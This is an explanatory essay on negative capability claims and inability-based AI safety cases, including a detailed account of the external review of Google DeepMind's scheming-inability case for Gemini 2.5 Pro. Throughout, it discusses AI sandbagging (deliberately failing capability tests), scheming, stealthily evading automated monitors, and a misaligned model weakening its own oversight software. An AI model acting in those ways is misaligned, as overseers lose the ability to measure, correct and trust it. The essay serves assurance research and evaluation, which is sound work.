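# Negative capability claims as the unit of AI assurance

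## What does it mean to say that an AI system cannot do something?

A negative capability claim is a claim that an AI system cannot do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen or break into a protected computer network. AI developers rely on such claims when they decide whether to release a model, because a system that cannot cause a given harm is safe in that respect whatever its users want. A negative capability claim differs from a report that the system has done no harm so far, and from a forecast that it will do none. All three are used in AI assurance, the work of giving regulators, customers and the public good reason to trust a system, and researchers disagree about which should matter most.

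### Safety cases

Claims about what a system cannot do are usually part of a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes as a reasoned argument that a system is unlikely to do significant harm when used in a particular setting. The developer writes the case, and an evaluator such as a regulator decides whether to accept it. For advanced AI, the paper focuses on catastrophic harm, and gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use as an example of a threshold.

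Safety cases come from engineering fields such as nuclear power, railways and aviation. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, engineers in these fields build to a precise specification. They identify hazards with methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it, and guard against each hazard with spare components, physical containment and procedures. An engineer can often explain why something cannot happen, because somebody designed the part that prevents it. Developers don't design a large language model's abilities in this way. They train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. The difference is one of degree, since Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already handle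 probabilities, human operators and changing conditions. Even so, most claims that an AI system cannot do something have to be based on testing rather than on its design.

A common layout for a safety case is claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a worked template about cyberattacks. A developer might claim, for example, that a coding assistant cannot help an amateur break into hospital networks. Nobody can responsibly test that on a hospital, so the developer has to support the claim with others that can be tested. The developer may split the claim by route, such as tricking staff out of passwords or exploiting flaws in the hospital's software, which requires a side-claim that the list of routes is complete. Or the developer may substitute a similar claim, that the assistant scored no better than an apprentice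 in the trade on a set of practice problems, which requires a side-claim that the problems resemble the real job. The evidence for these claims can be test scores, expert opinion or a mathematical proof. A specific reason to doubt any part of the case, such as the testers having given the assistant too little time, is called a defeater, and Goemans and colleagues want developers to write the defeaters into the case.

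A developer's safety case may leave out an important danger, and the evaluator may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern when he analysed the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, and he proposed "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for failures. Clymer and colleagues take up the idea and recommend that independent experts write a case against the system and that the evaluator read both.

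### Has not, will not, cannot

Suppose a company has run its coding assistant for a year. The company might say that the assistant has not broken into a hospital network, that it will not, or that it cannot.

"Has not" is about the assistant's record, which anyone with complete logs can check. "Will not" is about propensity, meaning what the assistant tends to do, including in situations that have not yet come up. "Cannot" is about capability, meaning what someone could get the assistant to do by trying hard enough.

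One of these statements can be true when another is false. An assistant with the skill to carry out a break-in may never have done so because nobody asked. Another may refuse every such request until a user finds a wording that gets round the refusal, and then provide the attack. A third may attempt attacks at the slightest prompting but always fail because it lacks the skill.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, put two of the three into a formula. Their subject is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They split the risk into a product:

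P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

They doubt that anyone can yet put reliable numbers on these terms, but the structure is useful without them. If the chance that the system can scheme is at most 1%, the product is at most 1% even if the other two terms are 1, so a low enough chance limits the risk without any estimate of whether the system will scheme. The last term also depends on ability, since a system may scheme and still be too weak to do damage. Past behaviour is not a term in the product and can only serve as evidence about the terms. A year without a break-in is weak evidence about capability if no one tried to break in.

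### The claim written out in full

"The assistant cannot break into a hospital network" leaves most of its content unstated. In full, a negative capability claim has this form:

for every method m in E with cost(m) ≤ B: P(S in V completes T by method m, during t) < p₀

Here S is the system, V the environment it runs in, T the task and t the period. E is a class of elicitation methods, which are ways to bring out the most a model can do, such as prompting, adding tools, sampling many answers or training further. B limits the resources a method may use, and p₀ is the success rate below which the developer will say the system "cannot" do the task. Omitting any one of these makes the sentence too vague to test, or false.

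The effect of E is the best documented. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo and buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The model at first exploited 5% of those in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools and organises the work, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The claim "GPT-4 Turbo cannot exploit most of these bugs" was therefore true for one class of methods and false for another.

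Without B, the claim is false of almost any neural network. Further training counts as elicitation. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). With an unlimited budget, "eliciting" an ability can become building a new model that has it. A sensible B depends on whom the developer is worried about. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably elicit more than amateurs can, but may well elicit less than a state with money and specialists.

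The threshold p₀ has to be above zero because even random output could succeed. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or fragment of a word) at random. It has a tiny chance of printing a working attack on the hospital, so if "cannot" meant zero probability, the claim that UNIFORM cannot do this would be false. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* therefore treats a negative capability claim as a statistical test of whether the true success rate is below a chosen threshold. The claim must also specify what counts as one attempt. An assistant that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 300 with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If an attacker can make 300 attempts and tell which one worked, then E should include "try 300 times" as a single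 method, and the claim has to hold for that method.

Everyday language causes the most trouble when describing the task, T. "Hacking" covers everything from guessing a password to taking down a power grid. Goemans and colleagues specify the danger by naming an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target, for example a technical non-expert who finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The description of T should also state who performs the task. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model may be unable to create malware while an inexperienced programmer using that model can.

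The system and its surroundings also change. A hospital supplier that builds its product on another firm's language model may find that the firm has updated the model without notice, a problem Lee and colleagues stress. The S in the supplier's claim then no longer exists. V specifies whether the assistant has internet access, whether a filter screens its answers, and whether outsiders can download its weights and remove the filter. A claim that doesn't specify t covers all future time. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot develop biological weapons on the day of release, but keeps learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the steps it was missing.

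### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

The words "for every method" make the claim harder to establish than to refute. A tester can refute it with a single method that reaches p₀ within budget, while the developer has to cover all of E, including methods nobody has tried, to establish it.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests give lower bounds on ability and cannot give upper ones. When a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. When it fails, the testers have no principled way to tell whether they had elicited its best performance. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, similarly says that better prompting techniques keep arriving, so it is hard to know whether a negative result is meaningful or will be overturned by the next technique. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists among the limits of testing that models sometimes have abilities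 unknown to the research community. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that, in published work, evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but seldom produce rigorous evidence that it cannot.

A single success shows that the task is possible for the system, but not that its success rate exceeds p₀. On a multiple-choice question, the success may be only luck. Luck is an implausible explanation for a working attack on a network, because the attack is a long and exact piece of text. Harding and Sharadin add that, for some harmful abilities, people may reasonably worry about any situation in which the model succeeds, however rare.

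A model that fails a test of its ability might be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A deliberate failure can produce the same score as a real inability. Success doesn't raise this doubt, because a model can't produce a working exploit by holding back.

Some negative claims, however, are easy to establish. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, cannot process audio because its only input is a list of text tokens. This limit is built into the network and applies to every prompt, so no one has to run thousands of prompts to check the claim.

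Even here, whether the claim is true depends on what S stands for. *Zero-Shot Audio Captioning via Audibility Guidance* (2023) describes a system that uses GPT-2 to write captions for sound clips. The claim therefore holds when S is GPT-2 alone and fails when S is GPT-2 plus the rest of that system. The interface also mattered in the experiments behind *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which compared models from several providers on recorded speech. OpenAI's and Google's interfaces accepted audio, but Anthropic's accepted only text and images. No prompt or setting could get sound through it, so the experimenters gave Claude a text-based substitute. Time matters as well. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-4 a zero on each of its five kinds of auditory task, while GPT-5 earns points for speech recognition and for voice.

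The GPT-2 claim is easy because the model lacks an input that the ability requires. The dangerous abilities in dispute can rarely be ruled out this way. An attack on a hospital network consists largely of text, so a language model already has the right inputs and outputs. Whether it has the skill depends on billions of numbers whose joint effect nobody can work out by reading them.

### What the word holds fixed

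Lewis's account of "can" in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) fits the AI case closely. He proposed that to call something possible is to call it compatible with certain facts, and that context decides which facts count. Unlike an ape, Lewis could speak Finnish if the relevant facts were only about his larynx and nervous system. He could not if they also included his education, because he had never learned the language. It is therefore true in one sense that he could speak Finnish and true in another that he could not, and the mistake is to infer one claim from the other.

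Whether a language model can write an attack likewise depends on which facts are held fixed. It may be able to if only its architecture is fixed, but perhaps not with its present weights, and it is even less likely to be able to if a filter also screens its answers. Holding more facts fixed makes a "cannot" claim easier to defend, but it also gives the claim more ways to become false. For example, a claim that depends on the filter no longer holds once somebody steals the weights and can run the model without it.

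Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that Lewis's account is too weak. If "compatible" means logically compatible, then a person's speaking Finnish is compatible with never having learned it. That seems right. Similarly, the fact that a model saw no attack code in training does not logically imply that the model cannot write it. The developer also needs a reliable generalisation about what networks cannot do without such data. Long experience of people gives us such a generalisation about speaking Finnish. Lee and colleagues cite the lack of this kind of causal understanding of large networks as one reason the older style of safety case does not carry over.

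A second distinction, between general and specific ability, depends on opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. The same article describes the traditional "conditional analysis" of ability, on which a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

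Harding and Sharadin adapt that analysis to machines. Roughly, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They use "model" to mean only the core function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. Prompts, sampling settings and added software count as background conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the definition.

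Because "trying" sounds like a claim about the machine's inner life, it needs a test. A model asked for 23 + 34 might answer 57. If it was adding, its answer should change when 34 becomes 35, and stay the same when the question is rephrased as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" An output that changes with the numbers but not with the wording is best explained as an attempt at addition, whether or not it is correct. The evaluator discards the other outputs and counts successes among the attempts. A purely behavioural test will sometimes be inadequate, and the evaluator may have to look inside the network.

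If having a capability means that some set of conditions brings out success, then lacking it means that none does, which is again a claim about every set of conditions and so is hard to establish. A refusal is no evidence of inability, and neither is a wrong answer given without really attempting the task. On this account, safety training mostly changes a model's propensity to attempt harmful tasks and leaves its capability roughly unchanged. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models far less likely to attempt such tasks. Harding and Sharadin see reasons to think the underlying ability survives, including that a little further training easily undoes the effect.

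The same reasoning applies to an imaginary filter that catches every harmful answer. The model and filter together cannot deliver the harm, but the model alone still can, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still breakable.

They have trouble with the case of a model tuned so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to attempt the task. The ability seems to be gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. They suggest asking whether the model has some other action realistically available to it that would lead to the harmful one. In terms of the formula, a model that will not do the task under any method in E counts as one that cannot do it. Whether training ever achieves that depends on how much E contains, and E usually includes a little further training.

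Their account fits safety work less well in one respect, because it discounts coincidental successes, such as when the model has memorised the answer. That is appropriate for an exam, but a memorised exploit opens a hospital's network just as effectively as one the model understands. They allow for this by recognising abilities specific to a deployment, and a safety claim usually needs that looser sense of ability.

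### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate by asking how someone might show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

The claim that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe can rest on an inability argument or a control argument, which cover different settings. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that the system cannot cause one given the restrictions around it. Both require someone to search for ways the harm could happen, and a control argument also requires that the restrictions hold and the weights stay secure.

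Alternatively, the robber is free and able to steal the diamond but is deeply committed to obeying the law. A trustworthiness argument is a claim about propensity. It has to show that good behaviour under test will continue in use, including on rare inputs the tests never sampled. The last possibility is to hire a security firm and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe. In a deference argument, the manager stands for another AI system, whose judgement about safety is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers.

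Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because it is the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and they observed in 2024 that developers were already relying on it, whether or not they said so. It appeals because developers don't have to prove anything about a system's motives. Balesni and colleagues consider the science of alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, too young to supply a core safety argument. Barnett and Thiergart say that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring what a system is inclined to do. Tests that tempt a system to misbehave can reveal a bad disposition, but passing them can never prove a good one, because a capable system might recognise that it is being tested.

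There are two objections to this. The first is that the claim may be unprovable, for the reasons already given, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests of ability should not be the main ground for believing a system safe. The second is that the claim may stop being true as systems improve. Clymer and colleagues think arguments from capability tests can give strong confidence but extend poorly to more powerful systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They expected developers to rely mostly on inability first, then on control, then on trustworthiness. Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, took a similar view in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). She said the argument for safety rested on capability tests for the models of that time,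 and might later rest on tests of control or alignment.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can bound E. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle for human misuse, though they think current tests fall short. In that case E contains what attackers could do with the model, and testers who are reliably better than the attackers can search it. When the concern is a system acting on its own, E contains whatever the system might devise, and the system may use its abilities better than any tester can elicit them. Clymer and colleagues would answer this with a safety margin, by showing that the system fails at much easier versions of the task, so that even if testers had moderately underestimated it, it still couldn't do the dangerous version. This works best for a system like GPT-2, which is far from being able to cause a catastrophe. A more capable system has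 less margin.

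## How is an inability argument built, and how has one fared under review?

In their template, Goemans and colleagues write out an inability argument about cyberattacks step by step, using an imaginary system. Several of them worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in April 2026 outside reviewers published a detailed critique of that argument.

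### From a safety claim down to a test score

The template begins with the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also need branches for other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues deliberately put no number on "unacceptable", because a number would suggest that developers can calculate these risks, and they can't yet. One branch runs like this, from the top claim down:

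1. Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting.
3. The system cannot bring a technical non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
4. The system cannot do this on a set of practice problems about finding weaknesses.
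5. In automated tests with a human on hand to help, the system did not score higher than an apprentice on those problems.

The evidence at the bottom is the record of the scores and a second person's check of it.

The top claim covers novel attacks as well as conventional ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring. The developer commits to watching for new kinds of attack, revising the safety case if one appears, and taking the system offline in an emergency. This part of the argument is not about inability, and it has some obvious defeaters: harm could arrive faster than the developer reacts, a developer loses money by switching off a product, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

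For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, which the template calls risk models. Attackers come in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state. An attacker in the "technical non-expert" tier might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. Developers need to test only the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a system too weak for those is too weak for the rest. This reasoning depends on the same things being difficult for a model as for a person, so it fails for a model that gets stuck on a beginner's exercise but can spot a subtle flaw in a large body of code.

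The practice problems are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a specially built system and find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade, since the player either finds the string or doesn't. But they are proxies for real attacks, so the developer has to show that an AI system that fails the challenges would also fail at real attacks. The developer also has to justify the pass mark, which requires knowing how real non-experts and apprentices do on the same problems with only an internet search. Such experiments are expensive, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as a criminal would. The template also lists as a defeater that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose problems the AI system is bad at.

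Next the developer chooses how to run the tests. An experiment with human participants directly shows how much the system helps a beginner. But a technically able attacker could build the model into an agent, software that works through a task by itself, and the agent might do better than the attacker could by chatting with the model. So the template also calls for automated tests. The template's wording leaves a small gap, because a system that scored the same as an apprentice would satisfy the claim about the score but might also bring a beginner up to apprentice level, contrary to the risk model.

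Finally, the developer has to argue that the testing was good enough. Goemans and colleagues consider that a score could understate the system's ability because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system was sandbagging. If the attacker is a state, the testers would need to add tools, train the system further on relevant examples, and continue until more effort brought little improvement. Even then, a state might have a private collection of software flaws to train on. They propose a cautious pass mark, so that a moderate improvement in attackers' methods doesn't make the system dangerous. For sandbagging, the template relies mainly on further training with worked examples, and treats the problem as less pressing when the concern is human misuse.

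### Doubts that add up

The claim about the score is the most secure in the branch. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, treat it as following from the test record with certainty. The doubts are about the side-claims that connect the score to the real world. Some of these have no supporting evidence. For example, the template assumes that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low.

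If a conclusion C needs a side-claim W and sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ all to be true, and they are independent, then confidence in C is the product:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

Barrett and colleagues applied this to a small, seven-part piece of the template about how fast a developer could detect a novel attack and take the system offline. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. That calculation assumes the parts are independent, but the worst case without that assumption is nearly the same, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, and twenty independent parts at 99% each would give only 82% confidence in the conclusion.

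This arithmetic applies when every part has to be true. Separate arguments for the same conclusion could raise confidence instead. The inputs may also be unreliable. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners took a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one took a positive view. Barrett and colleagues tried to produce such numbers by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play different experts and estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven came out between 62% and 73%. Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that the model is right, but the defeaters do seem plausible.

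In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short public account of the work, AISI considers the template a good argument for a system with low enough ability. Confidence should fall as scores approach the level judged dangerous, because each uncertainty then matters more: whether the tests measure the real ability, whether the pass mark is in the right place, and whether the system is sandbagging. A stronger system would need further arguments, for instance that safeguards prevent misuse. AISI expects these arguments to still use inability claims, since safeguards against human misuse are not enough if the system can cause harm on its own initiative.

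### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's case is about an AI system acting on its own initiative. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues sketched this type of argument, which they called "scheming inability", and acknowledged that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions it needed. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one the following year in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally.

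The case turns on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act against the wishes of overseers without their noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and about one's own deployment, being able to use those facts, and seeking out more. As Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set it out, the argument runs:

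- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
- Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm.

The logic is valid, and the conclusion holds as long as either the stealth tests or the awareness tests are sound. Having two sets of tests offers less protection if one cause, such as sandbagging, could make both misleading.

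DeepMind set the bar at top human-level stealth by analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind appealed to expert consensus. It then tested the model for both abilities with five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests.

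The analogy with employees makes DeepMind's argument a hybrid of an inability argument and a control argument. By Clymer and colleagues' definition, an inability argument should hold even on an unmonitored server, but DeepMind's holds only where humans are watching, because a model needs less stealth when humans are less watchful. The reviewers noticed on first reading that it looked partly like a control argument, but they did not develop the point.

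### How the reviewers worked

Six people carried out the review, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The team used Assurance 2.0, a framework for safety cases in engineering generally. Robin Bloomfield, one of the framework's two inventors, co-wrote the review.

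Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want a safety case to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have dealt with every doubt they could find and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Each step of reasoning should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Where a step falls short, the author must add the missing premise as a side-claim and support it, so a reviewer can see exactly what the argument depends on. The author also searches for defeaters and either answers them or changes the system. Small doubts may remain, but someone has to assess and accept the risk.

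The framework also has a particular way of weighing evidence. Suppose a model fails a test. That supports the claim that it lacks an ability only if a model that *had* the ability would have been less likely to fail. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering, for a claim c and evidence e, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The result is near zero when the evidence fits the claim and its opposite equally well, and negative when it fits the opposite better.

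The six reviewers first read DeepMind's paper separately, to avoid influencing each other, and many of their final criticisms appeared in their first notes. They then checked the logic, drew up their own model of the system and its surroundings, and worked out ways the system could cause severe harm. They weighed the test results and wrote arguments against the case.

Much of the reviewers' difficulty was in establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The case left three parts of a full negative capability claim partly undefined: the system, its surroundings and the task. DeepMind did not specify whether the system was the bare language model or the model with its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. "Severe harm" was also undefined, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing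 losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The headline claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, was also broader than the argument, which covered only harm through scheming.

### Does severe harm require stealth and awareness?

The reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers argue that access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks were what mattered in both cases.

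Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the $1 billion threshold for severe harm, since Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with a model that deliberately works against its overseers. The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as DeepMind's diagram states it, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. It does not refute a narrower premise about deliberate harm, but it gives reason to doubt it, because an engineer who wanted to cause the same outage, and knew which update would do it, could have sent out that update with no more concealment than the actual one needed.

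The reviewers also objected that a model's environment can make up for capabilities it lacks. A prompt may tell the model where it is running, so it doesn't have to work this out. Software that chains many small actions together may cause harm even if no single action looks suspicious. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to live systems, a colleague approves a plausible change, and Google Cloud suffers a widespread outage. This requires neither stealth nor situational awareness. An outage caused by an honest mistake would fall outside the argument about scheming, though the headline claim covers it.

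If, as these objections suggest, either ability can be enough for severe harm when the surroundings supply the rest, then showing that the model lacks one of them proves little. DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, and the case would lose the protection of having two branches.

There was little evidence for the premise. The paper labelled its support for the oversight claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. They concluded that the sources behind the supposed expert consensus show that situational awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety, but not that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm. One of the sources also discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness.

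### What the test results support

The reviewers weighed the test results for each ability by asking whether the tests measure it (proxy validity), whether the model really did badly on them (benchmark performance), and whether failing them means that the deployed system lacks the ability (transfer). They judged how strongly the evidence confirmed each claim as follows.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
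|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The deployed system lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, carry it out and remove the traces. In the other, it had to express forbidden content in a way that an automatic monitor would miss. A model with excellent stealth should do well on both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. A third test involved breaking rules strategically over a long task, but a model could fail it through poor planning rather than poor stealth. The "decision sabotage" test, in which models tried to influence a person's decision, measured persuasion as much as stealth. Current models swayed people without detection between 35% and 56% of the time, so the results offer little reassurance.

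The reviewers counted the eleven awareness tests as only about three distinct tests. Nine required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, and the other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model might fail these tests because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Almost every test took place within a single session, whereas a deployed system with a memory could learn about its surroundings gradually.

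Transfer was the weakest step for both abilities. The reviewers' model of a deployed system had eleven components, including the prompt, memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. DeepMind tested only one of them, the language model.

The same test results can support a narrow claim moderately and a broad one only weakly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that lacks the tested skills fails the tests 90% of the time, and a model that has them fails 30% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure gives (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Someone who began at 50% confidence that the model lacked the skills would now be at 75%. The broad claim is false if the system is dangerous in deployment, perhaps because its tools and memory make up for what the bare model lacks. In that case, the bare model might fail the tests 70% of the time. The measure falls to 0.2 / 1.6, or about 0.13, and confidence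 rises only from 50% to 56%, because the model is more likely to fail the tests when the broad claim is false than when the narrow one is.

The reviewers gave no such numbers because the inputs would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. They reported that the exercise made them examine the evidence closely but that its outputs were not directly useful. Their ratings are best read as the considered opinion of a few informed people.

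### Three arguments against the case

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a second team write a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. The idea resembles the "risk cases" that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod crash. The reviewers wrote three countercases with a more modest aim. They argued only that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, not that it would.

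One counter-case disputes the use of test results, and its most serious objection is that a model might sandbag, or underperform on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but according to the reviewers it took no measures to prevent or detect sandbagging, and did not examine how far its conclusion depended on the model not sandbagging. The problem is worse here than in the cyber template, because a model needs some situational awareness to realise that it is being tested and would benefit from failing. The tests of situational awareness are therefore least reliable for the models most likely to have it. The reviewers list the "absence of a proof" against sandbagging among the gaps. Proof is a lot to ask, but DeepMind could have offered evidence, such as the results of further training designed to bring out hidden ability.

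Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind never specified who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or who can shut the model down. The comparison with employees is also doubtful, because AI systems work faster than people, produce more than people can read, and run as many copies that may all fail in the same way. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. And if AI systems help write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight the argument relies on.

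The remaining objection is that testing the product is not enough, however good the tests. Nothing guarantees that results for one version apply to the next, that the testing software works, or that managers will listen to bad news. Other safety-critical industries require evidence about the organisation as well as the product. AISI had said of its own template that a full safety case would also include arguments about safety culture and staff training.

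### Was it fair to judge the case this way?

Before criticising the case, the reviewers called its argument clearly presented and its tests thoughtful, and commended DeepMind for making the tests public. They found the case more explicit about its structure and weak points than most published justifications for deploying a frontier model. Their detailed list contains twenty defeaters, and they note that DeepMind had already identified ten of them.

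They also judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, though they admitted they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The evidence is mixed. The public model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still used the word "exploratory". The paper's lack of a hazard log and a formal acceptance of the remaining risk is a real omission if it helped to decide how the company used the model, but hardly a fault if it was research.

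In April 2026, DeepMind began adding "tracked capability levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, according to an update to its original announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new version includes one for stealth and situational awareness.

The reviewers concluded that the gaps reflected the state of the field, not DeepMind in particular, which is too generous about some of them. Without any scientific advance, DeepMind could have defined severe harm and internal deployment, narrowed its headline claim to scheming, and written awareness tests that did not mostly involve configuration files. It could also have collected more human scores for comparison, since those it had were few and noisy, and tested the model with the tools and memory that employees would actually use. The premise that harm requires top human-level stealth is also specific to this case. The cyber template has no such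 premise because it assumes no safeguards.

Other criticisms would apply to any inability argument based on tests of behaviour. A model that fails a test may have the ability but not have used it. Proxy tasks always differ from real ones, and each new tool or memory system can widen the difference. The reviewers add that engineers typically have to show that a system capable of severe harm has a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing the system only from outside. How much this weakens an inability argument depends on the standard society sets. The 0.1% chance of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example is far more lenient, but even that is hard to establish from a modest number of failed attempts.

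Inability arguments also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case in established industries as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. An inability argument needs this upkeep more than most, because its developer is usually working to make the main premise false. Planning, understanding other minds and situational awareness all make a model more useful to customers, and could also help it scheme. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors for about four months. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that later tests found notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. DeepMind's case named no test result that would have ended it sooner.

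## How much does a run of failed attempts prove?

An inability argument usually rests on a count of how many times the model attempted a task and how many times it succeeded. In the reassuring cases, it never succeeded. How much this proves depends on how low a success rate the developer needs to show. About 300 straight failures support a claim that the success rate is below 1%, but testers would need about three million to support a claim that it is below one in a million.

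### Zero successes in n trials

Suppose a coding assistant tries to break into a practice network n times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

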